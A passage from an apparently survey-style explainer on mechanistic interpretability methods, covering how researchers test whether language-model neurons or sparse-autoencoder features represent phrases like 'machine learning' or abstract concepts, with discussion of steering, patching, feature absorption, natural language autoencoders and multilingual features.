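Each piece takes the dot product of its input with v_c and outputs u_c multiplied by the result. Training aims for only a few pieces to matter on any given token. To make sure that the others don't matter, it removes them wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible to the model's output.

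In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In an attention layer, two pieces together detect "it" followed by certain linking verbs, such as "is". An attention score multiplies something from one token by something from another, so it can respond to a pair of words without an MLP. Searching only the MLPs for a "machine learning" unit could therefore miss part of the mechanism. However, the model is about a hundredth the size of Llama2-7B, and the main case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets rather than compounds.

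### Inputs that separate a phrase from a concept

Suppose a search finds a neuron or direction that fires on "machine learning". It could be a phrase detector, which responds to those two words in that order; a word-sense feature, which responds to "learning" whenever the word means training a computer program; or a concept feature, which responds to the subject however a text expresses it. The following inputs should distinguish them.

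| Input | Phrase detector | Word-sense feature | Concept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "machine learning" | fires | fires | fires |
| "machine shop" | no | no | no |
| "distance learning" | no | no | no |
| "deep learning" | no | fires | fires, perhaps weakly |
| "she sat at the sewing machine learning to hem" | fires | no | no |
| "ML", in a sentence about software | no | no | fires |
| "apprentissage automatique" | no | no | fires |
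| "a program that gets better at spotting fraud as it sees more cases" | no | no | fires |

"Machine shop" and "distance learning" only rule out features that detect a single word. The sewing machine example is more informative because "machine" and "learning" appear next to each other by accident. "To hem" comes after "learning", so the model can't use it when processing "learning", but it can use the earlier word "sewing". That should be enough to keep a feature that depends on meaning inactive.

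Real features may not fit any of the columns. Judging by the "do it yourself" neuron, a feature could plausibly fire on "machine learning" and "ML" but not on the French phrase or the description. It would cover several spellings of one English term but not the concept. A word-sense feature might also respond to "apprentissage" if the model shares word senses between languages.

Some of the inputs need care:

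- "ML" can also mean millilitres, so the test needs recipes as well as sentences about software. A feature that fires in both has only learned the two letters.
- "Apprentissage" means learning in general, and the French phrase is complete only at "automatique". A concept feature may well be silent until then.
- The description has no obvious last word. A researcher might take the highest activation anywhere in the sentence, but a long sentence offers more chances for a stray activation, so the comparison sentences should be equally long.

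A feature that seems to detect "machine learning" could also be detecting the topic of the article. A feature for articles about AI would fire on "machine learning" in nearly every natural example, and probably on "the" in the same articles. To check for this, a researcher could put "distance learning" into an article about AI and "machine learning" into a list of evening classes. A feature for the phrase should fire on "machine learning" in the list but not on "distance learning" in the article, and a topic feature should do the reverse.

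Each row needs more than one sentence. With a few hundred, a researcher could report how often and how strongly the candidate fires in each row, compared with "machine learning" itself. The researcher should also test the candidate on a large sample of ordinary text, since the neurons for "social security" passed a test on near misses but turned out to fire on many other things.

### Misleading examples and labels

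Top examples are misleading because they omit the weak activations. For example, a candidate feature might have an average activation of 10 on 500 tokens, all in "machine learning", and an average of 1 on 20,000 unrelated tokens. Its top 20 examples would all come from "machine learning", but the phrase would account for only 2.4% of the tokens on which the feature fires and a fifth of its total activation.

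Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes such a case, in which researchers thought they had found a feature for "God". A closer look showed that such a feature might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. This is a commentator's summary and gives no counts, but it fits what Elhage and colleagues found with their neuron for "left" and "right". The remedy is to read examples from every level of activation, including the lowest.

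Automatic labels have the same weakness, since the model that writes them usually gets only a sample of strong examples. OpenAI's score of 0.8 meant that an explanation accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour on its top examples, not on all text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later provided an open pipeline for labelling sparse autoencoder features and five new ways to score the labels.

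Different models can also give the same feature different labels. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists a feature from an early layer of GPT-2 Small that GPT-3.5 labelled "compound words or terms" and GPT-4o mini labelled "references to chemical compounds". Someone looking for evidence that GPT-2 represents compound words might easily cite this feature because of the first label.

Other data on the page make this reading very unlikely. The feature is active on only 0.006% of tokens, and compound words are far more common than that. The output tokens it promotes most are "compound" and "compounds", with "additive" and "oxide" further down. It is most likely a feature for the word "compound", perhaps mainly in chemistry. Testing it on "chemical compound", "compound interest", "sodium chloride" and "blackboard" would probably settle the matter. A feature for the word should fire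 on the first two, a feature for chemistry on "chemical compound" and "sodium chloride", and a feature for compound words on "blackboard".

A feature in Gemma 2 27B is harder to judge. One model labelled it "compound nouns or phrases", while another model's explanation was that it responds to longer words of several syllables, often uncommon nouns and adjectives. Many technical compounds contain long, uncommon words, so the same examples could easily have led to both labels. The tokens it promotes, such as "olge", "romeda" and "PasswordEncoder", don't help much in choosing between them. Testing the feature on short common compounds like "hot dog" and long single words like "refrigerator" would show which label fits better.

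### Features in a model that has learned nothing

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label them. To test the labels, they gave the Llama model passages with some tokens marked and had it predict whether the feature fired on those tokens.

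In many settings, the labels for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was wider in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. So the features in random models seem to depend on each token having a consistent input vector, which a random network preserves well enough for an autoencoder to find.

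Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "learning" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to stay low, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

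However, this measure can't identify a phrase detector. A perfect detector for "machine learning" fires only at the token "learning", so its entropy is zero, the same as for a detector for "learning" alone. A better test is to run the whole table of inputs on a copy of the model with random weights. That copy could easily yield a feature for "learning", and perhaps one that responds somewhat more when "machine" comes first. But it can't connect "machine learning" with "apprentissage automatique", because it hasn't been trained on any text. A candidate that responds to both phrases, and not to unrelated French, must therefore reflect something the model learned.

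### Testing what the candidate does

A feature can pass every test of what activates it and still have no influence on the model's output. To measure its influence, researchers change it and run the rest of the model. The simplest change is ablation, which removes the feature's contribution to the vector h at "learning":

h′ = h − f d

Here f is the feature's activation and d is its direction. Subtracting only this term leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Replacing h with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus the feature would also introduce the autoencoder's errors.

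Ablating the feature should lower the probability of continuations such as "algorithms" after "The company uses machine learning". It should barely change the predictions after "The company uses distance learning" or "The company has a machine shop". Ablating other features of similar strength gives a baseline. If ablation has no effect, the feature may be irrelevant, but the model may also have duplicate features, or later tokens may get the same information by attending to "machine" directly. The researcher could test this last possibility by repeating the ablation while preventing later tokens from attending to "machine".

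Steering is the reverse of ablation and adds the direction where the feature is absent:

h′ = h + α d

The number α sets the steering strength. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model then mentioned the bridge in its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the change. Steering also works with single neurons, using a neuron's output weights as the direction. Shone and Dunlap found that these directions steer a model about as well as directions obtained by training.

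Successful steering is only weak evidence that a direction represents the concept of machine learning, because a direction that merely promotes the word "algorithms" would also produce text about algorithms. A better test is to add the "machine learning" direction at "learning" in "distance learning" and ask the model for several things, such as the usual abbreviation, the French translation and a typical job in the field. If the answers change to "ML", "apprentissage automatique" and "data scientist", the direction represents the concept, or at least the term. If only the next word changes, the direction probably just promotes certain words.

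Steering can also push an activation far beyond its normal range. Patching avoids this by using a value that occurs naturally. Take two sentences of the same form:

- A: "The evening course on machine learning covers"
- B: "The evening course on distance learning covers"

The researcher reads the feature's activation at "learning" in A and puts it into B:

h_B′ = h_B + (f_A − f_B) d

The effect of changing only the feature can be compared with the effect of copying the whole vector from A. Suppose that "neural" has a probability of 0.1% after B, 4.1% when the researcher copies the whole vector, and 3.1% when only the feature changes. The feature's direction would then produce three quarters of the whole vector's effect. If it produced only 5%, the vector at "learning" would still carry the meaning of the phrase, but this direction would contribute little to it. The same comparison works for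 one neuron or a group of three, which makes patching the most direct way to find out how much of the representation lies in a single direction or neuron.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a vector in sentences, without a dictionary of features. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. A researcher could give the trained model the vector at "learning" and ask which field the text is about. Such a tool needs training examples where researchers already know, at least roughly, what the activations contain.

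Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. They use two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, writes a text z about an activation h. The other, the reconstructor (AR), has to recover h from the text alone. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

This method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of feature activations. It doesn't need an entry for "machine learning" in a fixed dictionary, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that such dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict. Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of text. The reconstructions then account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

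This loss doesn't require the text to be true, and the explanations contain false claims. They usually get the theme right but can be wrong about the details. For a passage about a dynasty, an explanation may name a king whom the passage never mentions. This is a problem here because, for a passage about training neural networks, the tool might well write "machine learning" whether or not the phrase appears.

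*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the problem with 40 conversations. A monitoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight alternatives. It picked the true account in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were accounts of other activations, but in only 56 to 64% when they were fluent accounts with one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%. The training rewards text that distinguishes one activation from others, and text can do that even if some of its claims are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism.

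More training doesn't solve this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Chen instead estimated the range of activations that would fit an explanation, rather than predicting a single one, and this curbed the growth in unsupported details in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved results by using activations from several layers and positions. They also found that long training can harm performance on some auditing tasks. Using several positions has a drawback for compounds, because an explanation based on both "machine" and "learning" can't show that the model has combined them at "learning".

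These tools describe a whole vector at one position, so on their own they give no evidence about a particular direction or neuron. Editing an explanation can produce a direction. In one experiment, Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Changing "machine learning" to "distance learning" in an explanation would also produce a direction. If it closely matched one from a sparse autoencoder, the candidate would no longer depend on one method's assumptions.

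The laboratories that developed many of these methods have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to AI safety. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components, but it now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need ways to monitor activations directly.

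Both teams are therefore less likely to soon produce a complete catalogue of a large model's features, where anyone could look up "machine learning". Researchers can still test one phrase without such a catalogue if they have an open model, a candidate direction or neuron, and a few thousand well-chosen sentences.

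## Are abstract concepts held as single features?

In the best-studied cases, the evidence fits a small group of related directions better than a single feature for each abstract concept. Researchers have found neurons and directions that respond to concepts such as French text or programming mistakes across very different wordings, and changing these neurons or directions often alters the model's output as expected. The methods used to find them also split many concepts into narrower features, although some of that splitting comes from the methods rather than the model.

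Two-word phrases can easily share neurons because no two of them can end at the same token. But abstract concepts can overlap, as in a French court ruling, which is both French and legal for thousands of tokens. If two independent contexts each cover 5% of a model's text, both are present at one token in 400. A neuron shared between French and legal writing would mix the two signals at those tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for neurons dedicated to single contexts, in the same Pythia models they had used to study compounds.

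### Neurons for French and for Go code

The researchers used speeches from the European Parliament in several languages, source code in several programming languages, and documents from different parts of the Pile. Any token of a French speech might activate a French neuron, so they averaged each neuron's activation over a whole sequence and trained probes on the averages. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded the best-performing neurons' activations on every token. Several fired almost exclusively in one context. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the word.

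Gurnee and colleagues also set single neurons to zero and measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

The larger model may have several neurons for French, or separate neurons for narrower things such as French legal writing. It may also depend less on such neurons to recognise French from the words themselves. Removing one neuron at a time can't distinguish between these explanations. But the small effect means that a neuron can respond almost exclusively to French without being the model's only representation of it.

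The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove even that these neurons respond to only one thing. The French neuron also fires on French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments in the code. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95 on test data, but less than half of its activations were on such titles, and the rest were on section titles. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports responded to almost anything about those sports, except for the "hockey" neuron, which appeared to respond to Canada.

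### One direction for many kinds of error

French can be recognized from individual words, so detecting it takes little understanding. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features for much more demanding concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each feature is therefore a direction in the residual stream, and few match individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

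A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language tested, it had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

A bridge is a particular object, so a better test of abstraction is a feature that researchers first noticed when it fired on "rihgt", a misspelled variable name in a short Python program. It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme programs but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it doesn't detect misspellings in general. It also fired on other mistakes that have almost no wording in common: division by zero, text supplied where a program needs a number, and false claims such as 1 == 2.

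The researchers then clamped the feature, meaning they fixed its activation at a chosen value. With a high value, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. With a large negative value, it predicted the result that a faulty program would have given if it had been correct. The feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so the second result is weaker evidence about its ordinary role.

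Another feature fires on the name of any function that adds numbers, even one that does so by calling another function. When the researchers clamped this feature to a high value while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This is good evidence that one direction can influence how a model applies an abstract idea, though it doesn't show that the idea has only one direction. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the model has many features for different kinds of programming error.

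The labels should also be treated with caution. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Claude 3 Opus rated about a thousand activations of the bridge feature, and that strong activations matched the label well while weak ones often involved other landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues point out that strong activations affect the output most. That is a fair defence of the steering results, but it doesn't explain what the weak activations do.

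### The same meaning in three languages

Translations allow a cleaner test, because they keep the meaning and change nearly all the tokens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced its answers with a 30-million-feature transcoder that replaces the MLPs in all layers. The three computations were very similar. One group of features represented the size expressed by "small", another the request for an opposite, and a third the language.

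The researchers then swapped these groups in the original model:

- Features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, replaced those for "opposite". The model gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages.
- Features for "hot", also from English, replaced those for "small". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Features for one language replaced those for another. The answer kept its meaning and changed language.

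The first swap worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, so other parts of the model may still have represented the original request. The method also gives the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are successes.

Every swap used a group of features, so the swaps do not show that a single feature represents a concept. Of 27 features the researchers judged to be shared between languages, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. "Opposite" therefore seems to correspond to several directions that largely overlap between languages. In the French diagram, the tokenizer divides "contraire" into several tokens, and the model combines them before the shared features for "opposite" become active.

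Lindsey and colleagues also measured how abstract features are at different depths. They translated paragraphs on many topics and, of the features active anywhere in either version, calculated the share active in both. For a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. This agrees with the rough layout Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, with a neuron for numbers of people as their main middle-layer example.

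The shared features for "large" are still connected more directly to the English word than to its translations, so the model seems to need extra steps to answer in another language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested whether shared features exist because English dominates the training text. It studied models trained on different mixtures of languages and found that shared representations form even when no language dominates.

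Results for grammar are similar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and a multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, to find features for grammatical number, gender and tense. Many of these features were active in several languages. Removing only these shared features reduced classifiers for the concepts to nearly chance accuracy across languages, so the features specific to one language were not enough for the classifiers to work well.

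### Splitting a concept into narrower ones

The number of features a concept has depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

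All three dictionaries describe the same activations, so the model's own representation of San Francisco did not change. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to whether a concept has a single representation. But a model can also split a concept internally. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and Python constants.

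Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that occurred more often were much more likely to have a feature. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. A reconstruction can still capture a concept that has no feature of its own by combining broader features. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

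### Absorption, or why a general feature fails to activate

Splitting produces narrower features that a person can still recognise, but absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that a feature for a general concept often fails to activate on particular examples because a more specific feature activates in its place.

"A Is for Absorption" studies a simple category, words that begin with a given letter, because the right answer is known for every word. A linear probe on Gemma 2-2B's activations identified the first letter well, and no single sparse autoencoder feature did as well. In one early-layer autoencoder, a feature for words beginning with S reached an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature there.

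The "short" feature contained part of the direction for S. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the vector as the main feature normally would. Removing the "short" feature severely disrupted the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers took the S direction out of the feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

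The autoencoder's training causes this. Let s be the direction for words beginning with S and h the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The vector for "short" is s + h. An autoencoder with separate features for s and h needs two activations of 1, which total 2. One feature pointing along s + h can rebuild the same vector with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both versions are equally accurate, so a penalty on total activation favours the merged one, as does a limit on the number of active features.

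Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one could occur only with another, as "short" can occur only with "begins with S", the general feature stopped activating wherever the specific one was present.

To measure how common this is in real models, they divided the number of absorbed words by the number the probe classified correctly:

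absorption rate = words with absorption / words the probe identifies correctly

They counted a word as a case of absorption only if the main features for its letter were all inactive and one other feature, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. This strict rule probably underestimates how often absorption occurs. They found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others. Rates were higher in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token, but showed no clear pattern across layers.

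A feature for machine learning might similarly fail to activate on "neural network" because a feature for neural networks has absorbed it. A researcher using the test inputs described earlier would conclude that the model has no general concept of machine learning, even though the vector may still contain the direction for it.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Despite splitting and absorption, the model could still have one direction for each concept, which the autoencoder obscures. Some concepts, however, need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps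 after another.

An autoencoder can describe a circle, which needs two dimensions, in different ways. If the circle has a radius of 1, four features pointing in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes can rebuild every point on it. A day halfway between two axes then needs two activations of about 0.71, for a total of about 1.41. With one feature for each of the seven days, every day needs only one activation of 1. The penalty on total activation therefore favours seven features, whether or not the model itself represents the days as seven separate things.

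Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, analysed this choice for curved surfaces in general, which they call manifolds. A dictionary captures a surface if a small, fixed group of k features can rebuild every point x on it to within a chosen error ε:

‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + z_k d_k)‖ ≤ ε

Each d is a feature's direction and each z is its activation, which changes from point to point. Alternatively, the dictionary can use different features for different regions of the surface. The autoencoders mostly produced a mixture of the two, with many redundant features and no clear separation between their roles. Bhalla and colleagues argue that features look unstable or meaningless when researchers inspect them one at a time, because the meaning lies in the group. They identify groups by finding features that tend to activate together or to exclude each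 other, and this recovered the true surfaces on artificial data.

They also report that ages, temperatures and colours form curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B, and that moving activations between known points changes the output smoothly. This suggests that the model represents each of these concepts as continuous, but researchers draw such curves through a limited number of observed points, and the positions in between may not represent anything.

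Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for days of the week. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the vector at the day's token around the circle of days in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers. Steps near a day had little effect while steps between days had a large one, so the model moved from one day to the next in jumps. Moving the vector in a late layer gave smoother changes, which may explain why earlier studies saw a continuous circle.

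The space between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle does not seem to represent the time of day. The researchers compared sentences that gave different clock times on the same day. Changing the time moved the vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as unrelated words such as "very rainy" moved it, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector halfway to the next day barely affected the predicted hour, but moving it by the same amount in a direction outside the circle shifted the hour by one or two.

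The gaps also remained in ordinary web text and in cases of uncertainty between two days. "Wednesday" therefore seems to have its own representation, in a space where its position relative to the other days also matters. Days of the week are discrete and each has its own word, so the result may not extend to colours or temperatures, which vary continuously in the world.

### A real family of features, or a fault of the method?

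A dictionary might have features for algebra, geometry and statistics but none for mathematics. If a concept can be a group of features or a region of activation space, this is not evidence against the model having a single concept of mathematics. Without further tests, though, that claim would be compatible with any result.

The model may have a general direction for mathematics that the autoencoder has absorbed into its features for algebra, geometry and statistics. If so, a probe trained to separate algebra from non-mathematical text should also recognise geometry and statistics, even though it has seen neither. Removing the probe's direction should make predictions worse in all three subjects. Chanin and colleagues used the same logic in their test on "short", which showed that the gap in the S feature was a fault of the autoencoder method.

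If the model has only a family of narrower representations, a probe trained on algebra should do much worse on the other subjects, and removing the probe's direction should mainly affect algebra. For a continuous concept, researchers also need to find natural text that falls between the known points and show that moving there changes the output meaningfully, a test that the circle of weekdays fails.

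Another check is whether the same features recur when an autoencoder is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none.

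Unstable features responded mainly to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details. The word "substring" appeared in automatic explanations for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% and 32.0%. Stable features also covered broader meanings more often. This is encouraging for anyone looking for features that represent phrases or concepts, but a feature can recur reliably without the model using it, and autoencoders can find plausible features even in networks with random weights.

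The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different dictionaries, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each autoencoder describes the same region with different axes. This supports the idea that concepts are subspaces only in a general way, because these subspaces had an effective size of about 60% of the whole activation space, far too large to correspond to one concept.

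### Concepts worked out from a description

In all these cases, the text names the concept or gives examples of it. A model can also infer a concept from a definition. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word. Each prompt began with up to 48 examples of other descriptions with their words. Llama-3.1 70B was right 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24.

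The researchers found a subspace in which the concepts keep the same arrangement from layer to layer, starting at about the middle of the model. To test whether the model uses it, they replaced the description in a prompt with a different one, then restored only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace. Around layer 42 of 80, this recovered 98% of the lost log-probability of the right word. Deleting everything outside the subspace left performance nearly normal until the last layers.

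Removing the subspace did less damage than these results might suggest. At the worst-affected layers, it lowered the log-probability of the right word by a little over 1, which cuts its probability by about two thirds. The model must therefore have other ways to reach the answer. The comparison with random subspaces was also lenient, because the method favours directions along which activations vary most. Almost any subspace chosen that way would contain more information than a random one of the same size.

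In a further test, more informative about individual concepts, the researchers took the difference between two concepts' representations in one set of prompts, rotated it to match another set, and added it to the activations there. This shifted the model's prediction from one concept to the other. Within this subspace, "moon" seems to correspond to a position whose relation to other positions stays much the same when the examples change. But all 1,854 concepts in this test were concrete objects, abstract only in the sense that different descriptions can lead to them.

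### Concrete and abstract words

A separate question is whether models represent words that are abstract in the everyday sense, such as "justice", differently from concrete words, such as "chair". Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied this in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, using four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence, asked how concrete one of its nouns was, and examined the vector at the end of the question. They also compared literal and figurative uses of the same noun, such as a rusty chain and a chain of events.

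In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for literal and figurative uses differed as early as layer 2. From the middle layers on, a single direction separated the two uses with an AUROC of about 0.90 in all four models. The researchers derived this direction from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, yet it scored about 0.95 on two collections of idioms. Classifiers trained on the full vectors scored 0.985 and 0.992.

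Ghosh and Jiang then asked the models to rewrite sentences while pushing activations along the direction. The table shows how many of 100 sentences people judged to have changed from one kind to the other.

| Model | Figurative to literal, normal | Figurative to literal, steered | Literal to figurative, normal | Literal to figurative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
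| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 68 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 52 | 67 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39 | 75 | 0 | 15 |

A word's concreteness in context is itself an abstract concept, so this is decent evidence that one direction can represent such a concept. But the researchers acknowledge that the direction may also carry related information, and steering towards figurative language had only a small effect. A direction for concreteness in general also doesn't show whether the model represents "justice" with one feature or many.

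If abstract words depend more on their context, a model might have to draw on more of the surrounding text to represent them. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) tested this by measuring how widely attention spreads over the other tokens at each layer, both in models trained on text alone and in models also trained on images. In the larger model with image training, attention was slightly more focused for concrete words, but the correlation was only −0.10, so concreteness accounted for about 1% of the variation.
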